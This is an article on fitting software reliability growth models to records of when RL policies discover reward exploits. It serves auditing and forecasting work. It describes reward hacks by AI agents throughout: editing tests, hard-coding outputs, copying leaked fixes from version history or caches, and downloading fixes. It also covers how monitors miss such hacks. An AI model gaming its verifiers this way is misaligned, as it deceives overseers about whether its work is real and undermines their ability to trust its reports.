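# Software reliability growth models fitted to reward-exploit discovery curves

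## Reward exploits and models of bug discovery

Software reliability growth models are statistical models of bug discovery. They use the times at which testers found earlier faults in a program to estimate how many remain and how soon the next one will turn up. Engineers developed them from the late 1960s onward, many of them on military and space projects. The reinforcement learning environments that companies now use to train AI models also have faults, which people find and repair during a training run, so the same models might fit records of those discoveries.

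Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the *policy*, by trial and error. For a language model, the policy is the network that picks each next word or command. An *environment* provides a task and what the policy needs to attempt it, such as a folder of code and a command line. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. A *verifier*, which may be a set of tests, a program or a second AI model, then assigns a reward, a number meant to measure how well the policy did. Training adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded behavior more likely.

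Software repair is a common kind of task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how the builders of a software repair environment take a past bug and its fix from a public code repository, reset the code to its state before the fix, and give the policy the bug report. The reward comes from hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. These tests are a proxy for a correct fix, and a policy can pass them without producing one. It can edit or delete tests, write code that handles only the inputs the tests use, or quit early with a signal of success.

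An *exploit* is one distinct flaw in an environment or its verifier that lets a policy earn reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. An *exploit use* is one rollout that earns reward through that flaw. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, give a simple example from a language model that the company General Reasoning trained in 147 environments. One environment asked for an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. So many of its test files had "error" as the right answer that a program printing "error" for every file scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 scored exactly that. This is one exploit, with 53 exploit uses if all of those sessions reached the score by printing "error" for every file.

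Reward exploitation predates language-model training. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but Zarov and colleagues had between ten thousand and a hundred thousand sessions to cover in each round of auditing, too many for people to watch.

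### Faults, testers and the decision to stop

Software engineers met a similar difficulty half a century ago. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, written for the US Navy, pointed out that nobody can check every path through the code under every combination of inputs for a system as large as the Trident submarine missile's fire-control software. So testers run the program and record a *failure* whenever it departs from its requirements. They trace the failure to a *fault* in the code and fix the fault. Failures come quickly at first, but each new one takes longer to find because fewer faults remain and those tend to be obscure. Eventually a manager has to decide whether to release the program or pay for more testing. That decision depends on how many faults remain, which the manager cannot observe.

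Cusick's *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) dates the first statistical model of the process to Hudson in 1967. Jelinski and Moranda, who worked at McDonnell Douglas Astronautics, developed a more influential one. According to Farr, they built it for the Navy Tactical Data System and for parts of the Apollo software. In the version they published in 1972, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, all equally easy to find, and every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Many people doubted that such models were valid. The usual reply from contractors was "our software does not fail", according to Norm Schneidewind, another pioneer, whom Cusick quotes.

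Early models plotted failures against calendar time, even though testers can't find failures while a program sits idle. In *A theory of software reliability and its application* (1975), John Musa of Bell Labs instead measured testing in execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, and converted the results to calendar dates afterward. A manager could then estimate how much testing a reliability goal would take and revise the estimate as failures came in. A sample printout in Musa's later *Software Reliability Modeling* shows the precision of one such estimate. After 136 failures in one project, the 95 percent limits on the eventual total were 136 and 182, which left between 0 and 46 failures still to come.

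Goel and Okumoto (1979) introduced the third classic model in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. They treated failures as random arrivals whose average rate changes as testing proceeds, and many later models take the same form.

Engineers still disagree about how well software reliability growth models predict reliability, even in software, the field they were developed for. Musa rated the estimates "good" for a program's present reliability and only "fair" for its future. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of defense systems, judged the models to be of "at best, limited use" for prediction, mainly because fixes sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability does not climb steadily.

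### How the terms correspond

To apply a growth model to a training environment, one has to decide what corresponds to a fault, a failure and each of the model's other terms.

| Software testing | Reinforcement learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Exploit | Auditors draw the line around "one exploit" differently |
| Failure | Exploit use | The verifier records it as a success |
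| Tester | Policy in training | Training makes the policy repeat what it finds |
| Execution time | Rollouts | Rollouts vary enormously in length |
| Debugging | Repair of the verifier or environment | Repair comes late, and the cheating may move elsewhere |

Exploit counts depend on how a study defines an exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, defines it as a single code patch that passes a task's tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. Zarov and colleagues group their findings by mechanism. Three patches that all recognize the same test input would be three exploits under Rajan's definition but one flaw when grouped by mechanism. Grouping by mechanism is closer to how reliability engineers define a fault, as something that one repair removes.

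Exploit uses are also harder to see than failures. A crash or a wrong output is visible, but the verifier gives an exploit use a good score, often a better one than honest work gets. In an environment that asked for a C compiler, one agent trained by Zarov and colleagues built a table of precomputed answers that scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. Auditors therefore have to search for exploits. The Avalon-M1 auditors searched the logs for telltale commands and, for the three best sessions in each environment, reconstructed what the agents had built and checked what it did. Auditors can also mistake a legitimate solution for an exploit. When Rajan asked an attacking model for cheating patches without showing it the reference fix, 31 percent of those that passed the tests were the reference fix. The discovery date in such a record is therefore the date on which an auditor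 noticed the exploit and classified it correctly.

In reward-exploit discovery, the policy acts as the tester. Zarov and colleagues call it "the most thorough auditor" because its rollouts exposed many kinds of flaw before anyone spotted them in code review. Unlike a human tester, who reports a fault and moves on, the policy becomes more likely through training to repeat whatever earned reward, and its abilities change during the run.

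In one respect, these models fit reward exploits better than ordinary software bugs. Jelinski and Moranda assumed that testers operate a program much as its eventual users will. That is often untrue of ordinary software, but in a training run the rollouts that uncover exploits are also the environment's intended use. This advantage disappears when a person or a separate attacking model searches for exploits before the run. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) make a similar point about fuzzers, programs that test software with generated inputs, in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. How often a fuzzer hits a bug reflects the fuzzer's own randomness, not how people use the product. By the same reasoning, an attacking model may find exploits at a different rate than the policy will.

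Rollouts, the most obvious replacement for execution time, vary widely in size. In the Avalon-M1 run, a single rollout could involve nine agents working for more than five hours. A task that needs one short answer also counts as one rollout. Counting the two as equal amounts of testing would repeat the fault that Musa found in calendar time. For a mixed set of environments, the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) may be a better *testing clock* than the number of rollouts.

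The models' assumptions about repair probably fit reward exploits least well. Jelinski and Moranda assumed that programmers correct each fault at once and add no new ones, and Farr already found a perfect correction process hard to imagine. Zarov and colleagues audited every one to three days, so an exploit could keep earning reward for some time before anyone closed it. In OpenSWE, a set of software repair tasks, agents had been reading the official fix out of the repository's version history. After the team removed that history, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub, and those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. Anyone fitting a growth model has to decide whether the download is a new exploit or a variant of the old one, because only a new exploit adds to the count of discoveries. Some repairs also blocked honest solutions.

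### What a forecast would be for

A reliability growth model is fitted to the *discovery curve*, the running total of distinct exploits plotted against testing time. The fitted model can be used to estimate how many exploits remain in the environment and how many new ones to expect in the next stretch of training, say the next ten thousand rollouts. The expected number of new exploits per unit of testing time is the *discovery intensity*.

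An environment with more remaining exploits may produce fewer new ones in the next stretch of training. Fifty obscure exploits might yield only one discovery in that time, while five easy ones might all surface within a day. For this reason, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue against counting defects when deciding whether to release a product. They observe that ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, and their method bounds a user's chance of meeting an unseen defect without estimating how many exist. For a training run, the expected number of new exploits is likewise more urgent than the number remaining. The remaining count matters more to whoever maintains the environment and will later use it to train other policies.

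Rajan writes that before committing computing power to a run, the people who assemble its tasks need to know what fraction of them reward a wrong solution. In a sample of 49 software repair tasks, the measured fraction was 22.4 percent with one attacking model and 57.8 percent with a stronger one. Rewarding exploits trains the policy in the wrong behavior, and the damage may spread. Zarov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models that had learned reward hacks in coding environments later showed sabotage and other misaligned behavior elsewhere.

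An audit before launch can miss exploits. Zarov and colleagues carried one out, then merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of these fixes were for crashed sessions or unsolvable tasks rather than exploits, but leaks of the reference answer alone affected 60 environments. Repairs also take a lot of engineering time. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. With a usable forecast of exploit discovery, a team could decide how many hours to spend on repairs before launch and how often to audit afterward. If the forecast for the first week were high, the team might delay the launch, or launch anyway and keep saved copies of the policy to go back to.

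### Whether anyone has fitted one

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a fit of a reliability growth model to reward exploits. Searches of preprints and the web found none, but they could have missed a study that uses different vocabulary.

The closest related work is on security vulnerabilities. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) examines models that estimate the total number of vulnerabilities in a piece of software from those already reported. One of these models comes directly from Musa and Okumoto's later reliability work. The paper criticizes earlier researchers for counting the vulnerabilities in all versions of a program together, although the code had changed between versions. The first six releases of the Chrome browser follow different trends when analyzed separately. The same criticism applies with some force to an environment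 that its owners repair every few days.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has tried another way to forecast reward hacking. Its researchers steer a policy toward known exploits early in training, when these are still rare, and then correct mathematically for the steering to estimate how often the policy would use them without it. Early in training, the method underestimates the absolute rates by orders of magnitude. It also needs examples of the exploits, so it could not count undiscovered ones.

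Any account of how a growth model would behave on reward exploits therefore has to draw on three kinds of evidence and keep them separate. Results from ordinary software are plentiful, but they apply to reward exploits only as far as the correspondence in the table holds. Calculations on assumed numbers can show what a model would yield if its assumptions held. Measurements from real training are the most relevant but the least complete. Avalon-M1 is one source, and *Maco-RL* (2026) is another. *Maco-RL* describes models that copied reference solutions out of version history and leftover build files until the developers removed them. But Zarov and colleagues give only totals by category, without the date of each discovery, which a growth model needs.

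Planted exploits solve part of the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known hacks into command-line tasks, and software flags every use. The designers know how many exploits they planted, so they could check an estimate of that number, which is impossible in a natural environment. Farr describes the same method in software testing, where engineers inserted errors into a program to see what share of them the testers would catch. Nobody can verify that the planted errors are as hard to find as the ones that were already there, a weakness Farr saw in the method that also applies to planted exploits.

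## Turning a training log into a record of discoveries

A reliability growth model needs very little data. Musa's 1975 model uses only the execution times between failures. For reward exploits, the equivalent is a list of the testing times at which each distinct exploit first earned reward, plus the total testing time. A training log contains far more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run, for a model built for coding and other agent work, that generated over 100 million rollouts. To reduce such a log to a short list of times, someone has to flag suspicious rollouts, confirm which of them use exploits, group the uses into distinct exploits and find the earliest use of each. Two careful auditors could produce quite different discovery curves from the same log.

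### Flagging and confirming

Only rewarded rollouts can be exploit uses, so auditors start with those. When a software or terminal rollout passed its verifier, Reflection AI had a second model, the judge, check it against a written rubric of reward hacks. If the judge flagged the rollout, its reward for correctness dropped to zero. An auditor who had only the final rewards would therefore miss the flagged rollouts, which matter most to the audit, so the log should also keep the verifier's original score.

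Reflection AI gave its judge only the final patch. That may be enough to catch a patch that hard-codes the expected outputs, but a patch copied from a leaked reference solution looks like honest work unless the judge also has the commands that fetched the solution. Reflection AI dealt with copying separately, by deleting later commits and leftover files from the repositories.

Even the whole trajectory may not be enough to identify an exploit. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model labeled 40 trajectories after reading the task description, the agent's actions and the outcome. It missed 65 percent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. *BenchShield* also uses the grader's source code, which shows what exploits could work, and records of how the reward was produced.

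Even a much better monitor will produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets its monitors' thresholds so that they flag 2 percent of honest passes. If 10,000 rewarded rollouts included 20 exploit uses, a monitor with that threshold would flag about 200 honest rollouts and at most 20 exploit uses. False alarms particularly distort a discovery curve because a mistaken flag often resembles nothing seen before, so it is recorded as a new exploit. They also continue after real discoveries have become scarce, so the curve never levels off.

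Someone therefore has to confirm each flag. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every trial, and human reviewers then checked each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The reviewers counted a case only if the agent had carried out the action and the commands showed its purpose, and they left out eleven borderline cases. They also counted attempts that the environment blocked, which a record of exploits has to exclude because a blocked attempt earns no reward. Rajan, whose audit found correct fixes among the flagged exploits, confirms that a patch is wrong by finding a test that the patch fails and the reference fix passes.

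The cut-off for suspicion matters too. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), an AI judge scores how suspicious each run is from 0 to 1. The cut-off is 0.3 for an attempt, which includes probing for solution files, and 0.85 for an exploit. A successful exploit must also have earned the reward, and only successful exploits count as exploit uses for a growth model.

### One exploit or several

A single flaw can account for many entries in a training log. In one early *Maco-RL* run in CodeWorld, an environment where agents add features to existing software, models took leaked reference code in 12.33 percent of all trajectories and 42.84 percent of those that earned reward. If the run had included 10,000 CodeWorld trajectories, 1,233 would have involved the leak, but they would have added only a handful of exploits to the discovery curve.

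The number of exploits depends on how they are grouped. Across its coding tasks, *Maco-RL* lists fixes read from version history and code recovered from build folders, other source copies, package archives and package manager caches. An auditor could count all of these as one exploit, because in each case the agent had access to reference code. The paper illustrates three types, and counting by location gives five. Five is the best count if an exploit is defined as whatever one repair removes, since deleting the version history leaves the build folders in place. This definition is imperfect, though, because a single clean-up script could delete all five sources.

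The gap between a fine and a coarse count can be much wider. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks that found 219 distinct flaws in eight recurring classes. A curve of classes flattens sooner than a curve of flaws, because another flaw in a known class doesn't raise the class count. A model fitted to the classes would forecast few further discoveries even if new flaws were still turning up every day. The answer leaks in 60 Avalon-M1 environments pose the same problem, since they share one mechanism but may need 60 repairs.

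Small audits need grouping as well. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a language model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed four hacking rollouts, all from repeated attempts at the same task. These are four uses of what is probably one exploit. It is safest to choose the grouping rule before drawing the curve and to record the finest grouping available, because an analyst can merge categories later but would have to go back to the rollouts to split them.

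### Which event to date

Researchers date the start of reward hacking in different ways. The earliest possible date is the *first rewarded use*, when a rollout first earns reward through the exploit. A later one is a *sustained rise*. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) requires a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of outputs that use the exploit, at two checks in a row. By then, each exploit had earned reward 234 to 804 times. *SimHack* (2026) likewise forecasts the onset of detectable hacking. The last is *majority use*. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) generally classifies a model as reward hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones.

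Only the first rewarded use of an exploit matches the classical models. In those models, a fault sits in the program, each unit of testing has some chance of triggering it, and it counts as found at its first failure. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, allow programmers to repair the fault later, as long as repeat failures from the same cause are not counted. Thousands of uses of one exploit likewise count as one discovery, dated to the first rewarded use.

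An exploit's use begins a sustained rise after discovery, once training has rewarded the exploit many times. When the rise begins depends on how hard the flaw was to find and on how fast the policy learns from reward, and the classical models leave out the speed of learning. Some exploits never spread. If a policy used one three times and then dropped it, the environment would still have the flaw, but a record based on majority use would omit it.

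The delay between these events varies, so subtracting a fixed lag from the later date won't recover the earlier one. *Maco-RL* reports a fast case involving a lenient grader, which it treats separately from reward hacking. At step 93, one office-task trajectory earned full reward even though the environment had rejected 90 of its malformed tool calls. By step 95, all 256 office trajectories used for training contained rejected calls.

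Majority use is still the better event to record for a team that wants to predict when a run will go bad, and it is much easier to spot than one rollout among millions.

### Choosing a testing clock

Musa preferred execution time to calendar time because, in Musa and Ackerman's words, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." Their sample data show how much the two measures can differ. In one project, the third failure came seven days after the second, but after only 113 seconds of processor time. Failures 97 and 98 came on the same day, but 1,800 seconds of processor time separated them, about 16 times as long as the earlier gap.

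Switching from calendar time to execution time also made the models simpler and their predictions better, according to Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002), which adds that the best formula had varied from project to project while researchers used calendar time. When researchers can't measure execution time, Lyu accepts substitutes such as the number of transactions or test cases. Musa and Ackerman suggest counting commands and multiplying by the average time each one takes. They also add up the time on all processors, so a hundred parallel rollouts count as a hundred rollouts' worth of testing.

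In reinforcement learning, wall time has the same weakness as calendar time in software testing, because the amount of testing per hour can change. *Maco-RL* describes a run in which the number of devices generating rollouts increased from 32 to 40 partway through, so each later hour could include more testing.

Training steps avoid that problem as long as every step contains the same amount of testing. If a team doubles the batch from 256 rollouts to 512, discoveries per step will jump even though the policy is no better at finding exploits. Step numbers can also repeat. After three breakdowns in one run, the *Maco-RL* team returned to earlier checkpoints, from step 97 to 70, from 146 to 130 and from 187 to 170. The run had therefore performed 330 steps when the counter reached 270. The log held two different sets of rollouts for step 80, for example. The 60 abandoned steps had still tested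 the environment, so the measure of testing time should include them.

Counting rollouts corrects for batch size but not for rollout length. Over 200 steps of *Maco-RL* training, the average response in software repair tasks grew from 54,800 tokens to 74,900. If a longer rollout gives the policy more chances to find an exploit, discoveries per rollout will rise while discoveries per token stay the same.

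Token counts can mislead too. In CodeWorld, the average response shrank by 5 percent over the same 200 steps, while the number of actions per rollout rose by 43 percent. An agent finds a leaked file by issuing commands, so the number of commands may be the better clock for such exploits. All of these counts are easy to log, and having them lets an analyst check whether a forecast depends on which one is used as the clock.

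Each time the *Maco-RL* system sent out new weights, it discarded unfinished rollouts. These never reached the verifier, so an analyst can leave them out of the record, provided the same rule applies throughout the run. The system also kept some finished rollouts out of the training data because they had become too old. These did test the environment, so their tokens and any exploits they contain should stay in the record.

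### Late, missed and pooled discoveries

Auditors often notice an exploit long after the policy first used it. Reflection AI updated its rubrics during the run as the model found new hacks, and the *Occamy-1.0* developers fed confirmed cases back into their automatic detectors. Such updates can produce a burst of apparent discoveries even though only the detector has changed. To correct for this, auditors can keep the rollouts, run the final detector over the whole log, and date each exploit from its earliest use.

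The date of a discovery can still be ambiguous. In about one in five Beam training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours, and the policy could change during a rollout. Reflection AI recorded which version of the policy had produced each token, so an analyst could trace an exploit to the version that found it.

A team that keeps only audit dates can accurately record only the number of new exploits found between one audit and the next. Many growth models accept such counts. Lyu also describes assigning each failure a random time within its interval, but advises testing the model's fit afterward.

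Missed exploits also distort the curve. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a monitor that couldn't see the model's reasoning caught 86 percent of one model's hacks but 61 percent of those by models trained to have a particular character. A monitor that catches each use independently with a 61 percent chance needs 1.6 uses on average to catch a frequently used exploit, but has a 39 percent chance of missing an exploit used only once. The missing discoveries are therefore mostly rare exploits, and the curve flattens too early. Some misses aren't independent. For example, a judge that sees only patches may overlook copied fixes however often they occur. Catch rates may also drift as training changes the policy, since they differ between models.

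Pooling environments creates false bends in the curve. Between 26 and 52 percent of the way through the Beam run, Reflection AI trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, then only on software engineering until 65 percent. The software engineering tasks went unused in the first phase, so their clock should have stopped. *Maco-RL* added CodeWorld, with 3,104 tasks, in the second stage of training, and any exploits in it joined the pool then. Reflection AI also removed tasks after seeing new hacks in them, which removed any undiscovered exploits in those tasks too. Giving each environment its own clock avoids these problems but may leave most environments with too few discoveries to fit a model.

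### A worked log

In a hypothetical run of 200 steps in one software repair environment, each of the first 100 steps has 100 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, and each later step has 200 rollouts of 20,000 tokens. Auditors review the monitor's flags every 50 steps. When they confirm an exploit, they search the stored log for earlier uses.

| Step | What the rewarded rollout did | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
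| 12 | Copied the fix from version history | Confirmed |
| 20 | Passed with an unusually short patch | False alarm: a correct fix |
| 31 | Copied the fix from a build folder | Confirmed |
| 33 | Copied the fix from version history | Confirmed, repeat |
| 60 | Edited a test file | Missed by the monitor, found later in the log |
| 110 | Hard-coded the expected outputs | Confirmed |
| 145 | Edited a test file | Confirmed, led to the search that found step 60 |
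| 160 | Copied the fix from a package cache | Confirmed |

Without the false alarm and the two repeats, and with one exploit for each repair, the log yields five discoveries.

| Exploit | First rewarded use (step) | Rollouts so far | Tokens so far (millions) | Tokens since previous discovery (millions) | Noticed at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | 12 | 1,200 | 12 | 12 | 50 |
| Build folder | 31 | 3,100 | 31 | 19 | 50 |
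| Test file | 60 | 6,000 | 60 | 29 | 150 |
| Hard-coded outputs | 110 | 12,000 | 140 | 80 | 150 |
| Package cache | 160 | 22,000 | 340 | 200 | 200 |
| None (end of run) | 200 | 30,000 | 500 | 160 | |

The pace of discovery seems to have settled when measured in steps, since the last two discoveries each took 50, but it is clearly slowing in tokens, since the last discovery took two and a half times as many as the one before. How the exploits are grouped matters even more than the choice of unit. If the auditors treat the three copying exploits as one leak, the record shrinks to three discoveries, with none in the last 360 million tokens of a 500-million-token run. A record of only the exploits that reached majority use would have a single entry if version history was the only one that became common.

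The record should include the last row of the table, which marks the end of the run. The discovery times of any remaining exploits are unknown except that they lie beyond this cut-off, which statisticians call *censoring*. The 160 million tokens without a discovery are evidence that any remaining exploits are hard to find. A record that stopped at the package cache exploit would omit this evidence and make discovery look faster than it was. Detection lag causes the opposite error. If the auditors had skipped their review at step 200, the package cache exploit would be missing and the end of the run would appear to have fewer discoveries than it did. The record should then end at step 150, the last point the auditors had reviewed.

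## The Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Musa models

Each growth model has its own formula for how discovery slows down. Jelinski and Moranda proposed one model, Goel and Okumoto another, and Musa two, the second with Okumoto. The first three have the same average curve, which levels off at a finite number of exploits. The Musa–Okumoto curve can look almost identical early in a run but never levels off.

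Suppose an environment has 40 exploits, all rollouts are about the same length, and the policy has a 50% chance of finding any given exploit within 10,000 rollouts. These assumptions are enough to compare all four models.

### Jelinski–Moranda: a fixed number of exploits

The models start from the time it takes to find a single exploit. If every rollout has the same small chance *p* of earning reward through the exploit, the chance that the policy has not found it after *t* rollouts is (1 − p)ᵗ, which is very nearly exp(−pt). The waiting time is therefore approximately exponential. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, justified the exponential distribution for software in the same way, by imagining a fault that a small proportion of randomly chosen inputs will trigger. The distribution is memoryless, so a policy that has missed an exploit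 for 10,000 rollouts has the same chance of finding it in the next one as it had at the start.

Jelinski and Moranda's model has *N* exploits, and the policy finds each of them at the same rate φ. This is the per-exploit discovery rate. At the start the discovery intensity is Nφ, and each discovery takes one exploit out of the pool. Before discovery number *i* the intensity is therefore

φ(N − i + 1).

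The intensity stays constant between discoveries and drops by φ at each one. The average wait for discovery *i* is one divided by the intensity during that wait. In the example, φ is about 0.0000693 per rollout, so the average wait is 361 rollouts for the first exploit, 721 for the 21st and 14,427 for the last. Finding all 40 takes about 61,700 rollouts on average, and the last exploit accounts for nearly a quarter of them.

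Joe and Reid (1985), in *On the Software Reliability Models of Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood*, described the same model in terms of the discovery times themselves. Each of the *N* exploits has an independent, exponentially distributed discovery time with rate φ. These times, sorted from shortest to longest, are called *order statistics*. If testing ends before all *N* exploits are found, only the earliest times are observed.

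The two descriptions agree because the shortest of several independent exponential times is also exponential. The probability that all *N* times exceed *t* is exp(−φt) raised to the power *N*, or exp(−Nφt), so the shortest time has rate Nφ, which is the intensity before the first discovery. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the remaining time for each of the other N − 1 is still exponential with rate φ, and the wait for the second discovery is exponential with rate (N − 1)φ. Repeating the argument gives a rate of φ(N − i + 1) for discovery *i*.

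Under the second description, the policy has found each exploit by time *t* with probability 1 − exp(−φt), so the expected number found is N(1 − exp(−φt)). In the example, this average discovery curve reaches 20 exploits after 10,000 rollouts, 30 after 20,000 and 35 after 30,000.

### Goel–Okumoto: an uncertain number

In Goel and Okumoto's model the number of exploits found by time *t* has a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events. Its mean is

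m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)),

where *a* is the expected total and *b* is the per-exploit discovery rate. The expected number remaining is a·exp(−bt). The discovery intensity is *b* times this remainder, an assumption that *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists among the model's foundations.

The formula follows from Jelinski and Moranda's model if *N* is itself a Poisson number with mean *a*, a result that Miller credits to Langberg and Singpurwalla. Write *q* for 1 − exp(−φt), the chance that the policy has found a given exploit by time *t*. The probability that it has found *k* exploits while *r* remain is the Poisson probability of k + r exploits in total, multiplied by the binomial probability that exactly *k* of them have turned up:

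[exp(−a) aᵏ⁺ʳ / (k+r)!] × [(k+r)! / (k! r!)] qᵏ (1 − q)ʳ.

The two (k+r)! terms cancel, and the rest separates into two factors:

[exp(−aq) (aq)ᵏ / k!] × [exp(−a(1−q)) (a(1−q))ʳ / r!].

The first factor is a Poisson probability with mean aq, which is Goel and Okumoto's m(t) with b equal to φ. The second is a Poisson probability for the remainder, with mean a·exp(−bt). The same algebra works for any number of separate intervals of testing. The counts in those intervals are then independent Poisson numbers, which defines a Poisson process.

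In Goel and Okumoto's model, the probability splits into a product, so the number of exploits found carries no information about the number remaining, provided *a* and *b* are known. Suppose the policy finds 26 exploits in the first 10,000 rollouts, six more than expected. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, if *N* is exactly 40, each discovery reduces the number remaining by one, so 14 remain and the forecast for the next 10,000 rollouts is 7. In Goel and Okumoto's model, 40 is only the expected total, averaged over environments of this kind. The expected number remaining is still 20 and the forecast is 10, because finding 26 exploits suggests that this environment had more than most, not that fewer are left.

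In practice, an analyst has to estimate *N* and *a* from the record, and Miller proved that an analyst who does so can't tell from a single run which of the two models is right. Given the number of discoveries in a period, both models treat the discovery times as independent draws from the same truncated exponential distribution. The count doesn't help either, because either model can fit any single count with a suitable *N* or *a*. Outside information might help, such as a known upper limit on the number of exploits.

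*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives Goel and Okumoto's curve from a model of language-model agents. It treats an agent's run as a Markov chain, a series of states such as planning or calling a tool in which the next state depends only on the present one. The run ends in success or failure. The simplest version has one intermediate state, and at each step the agent has a small chance of completing the task and a much smaller chance of failing for good. As both chances shrink and the number of steps grows to match, the probability of success by a given step approaches 1 − exp(−bt), which is Goel and Okumoto's curve with *a* equal to 1. The derivation concerns how long one agent takes to complete its task. The same mathematics describes how long a policy takes to discover a single exploit if the discovery rate is constant, but the derivation is not evidence that real exploits have constant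 discovery rates.

### Musa's two models

Musa wrote the intensity as a function of μ, the expected number of exploits found so far. In his *basic model*,

λ = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀),

where λ₀ is the intensity at the start and ν₀ is the expected total. Each expected discovery lowers the intensity by the same amount. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, a fit to 98 software failures puts λ₀ at 12.97 failures per hour of processor time and ν₀ at 105. Seven failures, or a fifteenth of the total, are still to come, so the intensity should have fallen to about a fifteenth of 12.97, or 0.86. Their program's printout gives 0.85.

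The intensity is the rate at which μ grows, so the formula is a differential equation, dμ/dt = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀). Its solution is

μ(t) = ν₀(1 − exp(−λ₀t/ν₀)).

Musa's curve is the same as Goel and Okumoto's, with *a* equal to ν₀ and *b* equal to λ₀/ν₀. Musa's version has a practical advantage because engineers can predict both parameters before testing, as Musa and Ackerman explain, using earlier releases, similar programs or published averages. Builders of training environments would have to collect comparable data before they could do this.

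The other model comes from Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*. It replaces the straight line with an exponential:

λ = λ₀ exp(−θμ).

Each expected discovery now lowers the intensity by the same percentage, roughly 3 percent if θ is 0.03. To get the discovery curve, rearrange dμ/dt = λ₀ exp(−θμ) as exp(θμ) dμ = λ₀ dt and integrate both sides from zero. That gives (exp(θμ) − 1)/θ = λ₀t, and therefore

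μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt).

A logarithm grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so this model has no finite total. Its intensity at time *t* is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt). Late in a run, the intensity halves only when the total amount of testing doubles. In the finite models, the example's intensity halves every 10,000 rollouts throughout the run.

The logarithmic curve suits an environment with a few obvious exploits and many rare ones. The policy tends to find the obvious ones first, and each accounts for a large share of the intensity. Removing the rarer ones found later reduces the intensity less. Musa and Ackerman recommend the model for software whose users run some operations far more often than others.

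Miller worked out the mix of discovery rates that produces exactly this curve. It requires infinitely many exploits, with about the same number in each tenfold band of rarity. Among the rare exploits, for example, about as many have a rate between one in a million and one in ten million rollouts as between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The combined rate is still finite, because each band contributes only a tenth as much as the one before. Miller also cites experiments in which Nagel debugged the same programs many times. The fault rates fell by a roughly constant ratio from one fault to the next, which also spreads them roughly evenly across the bands. Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, derived the logarithmic curve from a model with finitely many faults and unequal rates, by letting the number of faults grow toward infinity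 while the rates shrank toward zero.

This model can't be used to estimate how many exploits remain, because its expected eventual total is infinite. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) explains that in any Poisson model, the expected number remaining is the expected eventual total minus the number expected so far. An analyst can still use the model for an environment with a large but finite number of exploits, since Miller showed that an infinite list can approximate a long finite one.

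### Finite and infinite forecasts from the same start

In the example, the discovery intensity starts at 2.77 exploits per 1,000 rollouts. With the same starting intensity and θ = 0.031, Musa and Okumoto's model also gives 20 expected discoveries in the first 10,000 rollouts. The two curves are hard to tell apart over that period. At 5,000 rollouts, the finite models give 11.7 expected discoveries and the logarithmic model gives 11.5. The table shows the expected number of new exploits in each stretch of training.

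| Stretch of training | Finite models | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 rollouts | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| Total by 100,000 | 40 | 73 |

For the next 10,000 rollouts, the choice of model hardly matters. A Poisson count with a mean of 10 typically varies by about 3 in either direction, which is more than the gap between the forecasts. A team deciding how many engineers to keep on repairs next week could use either forecast.

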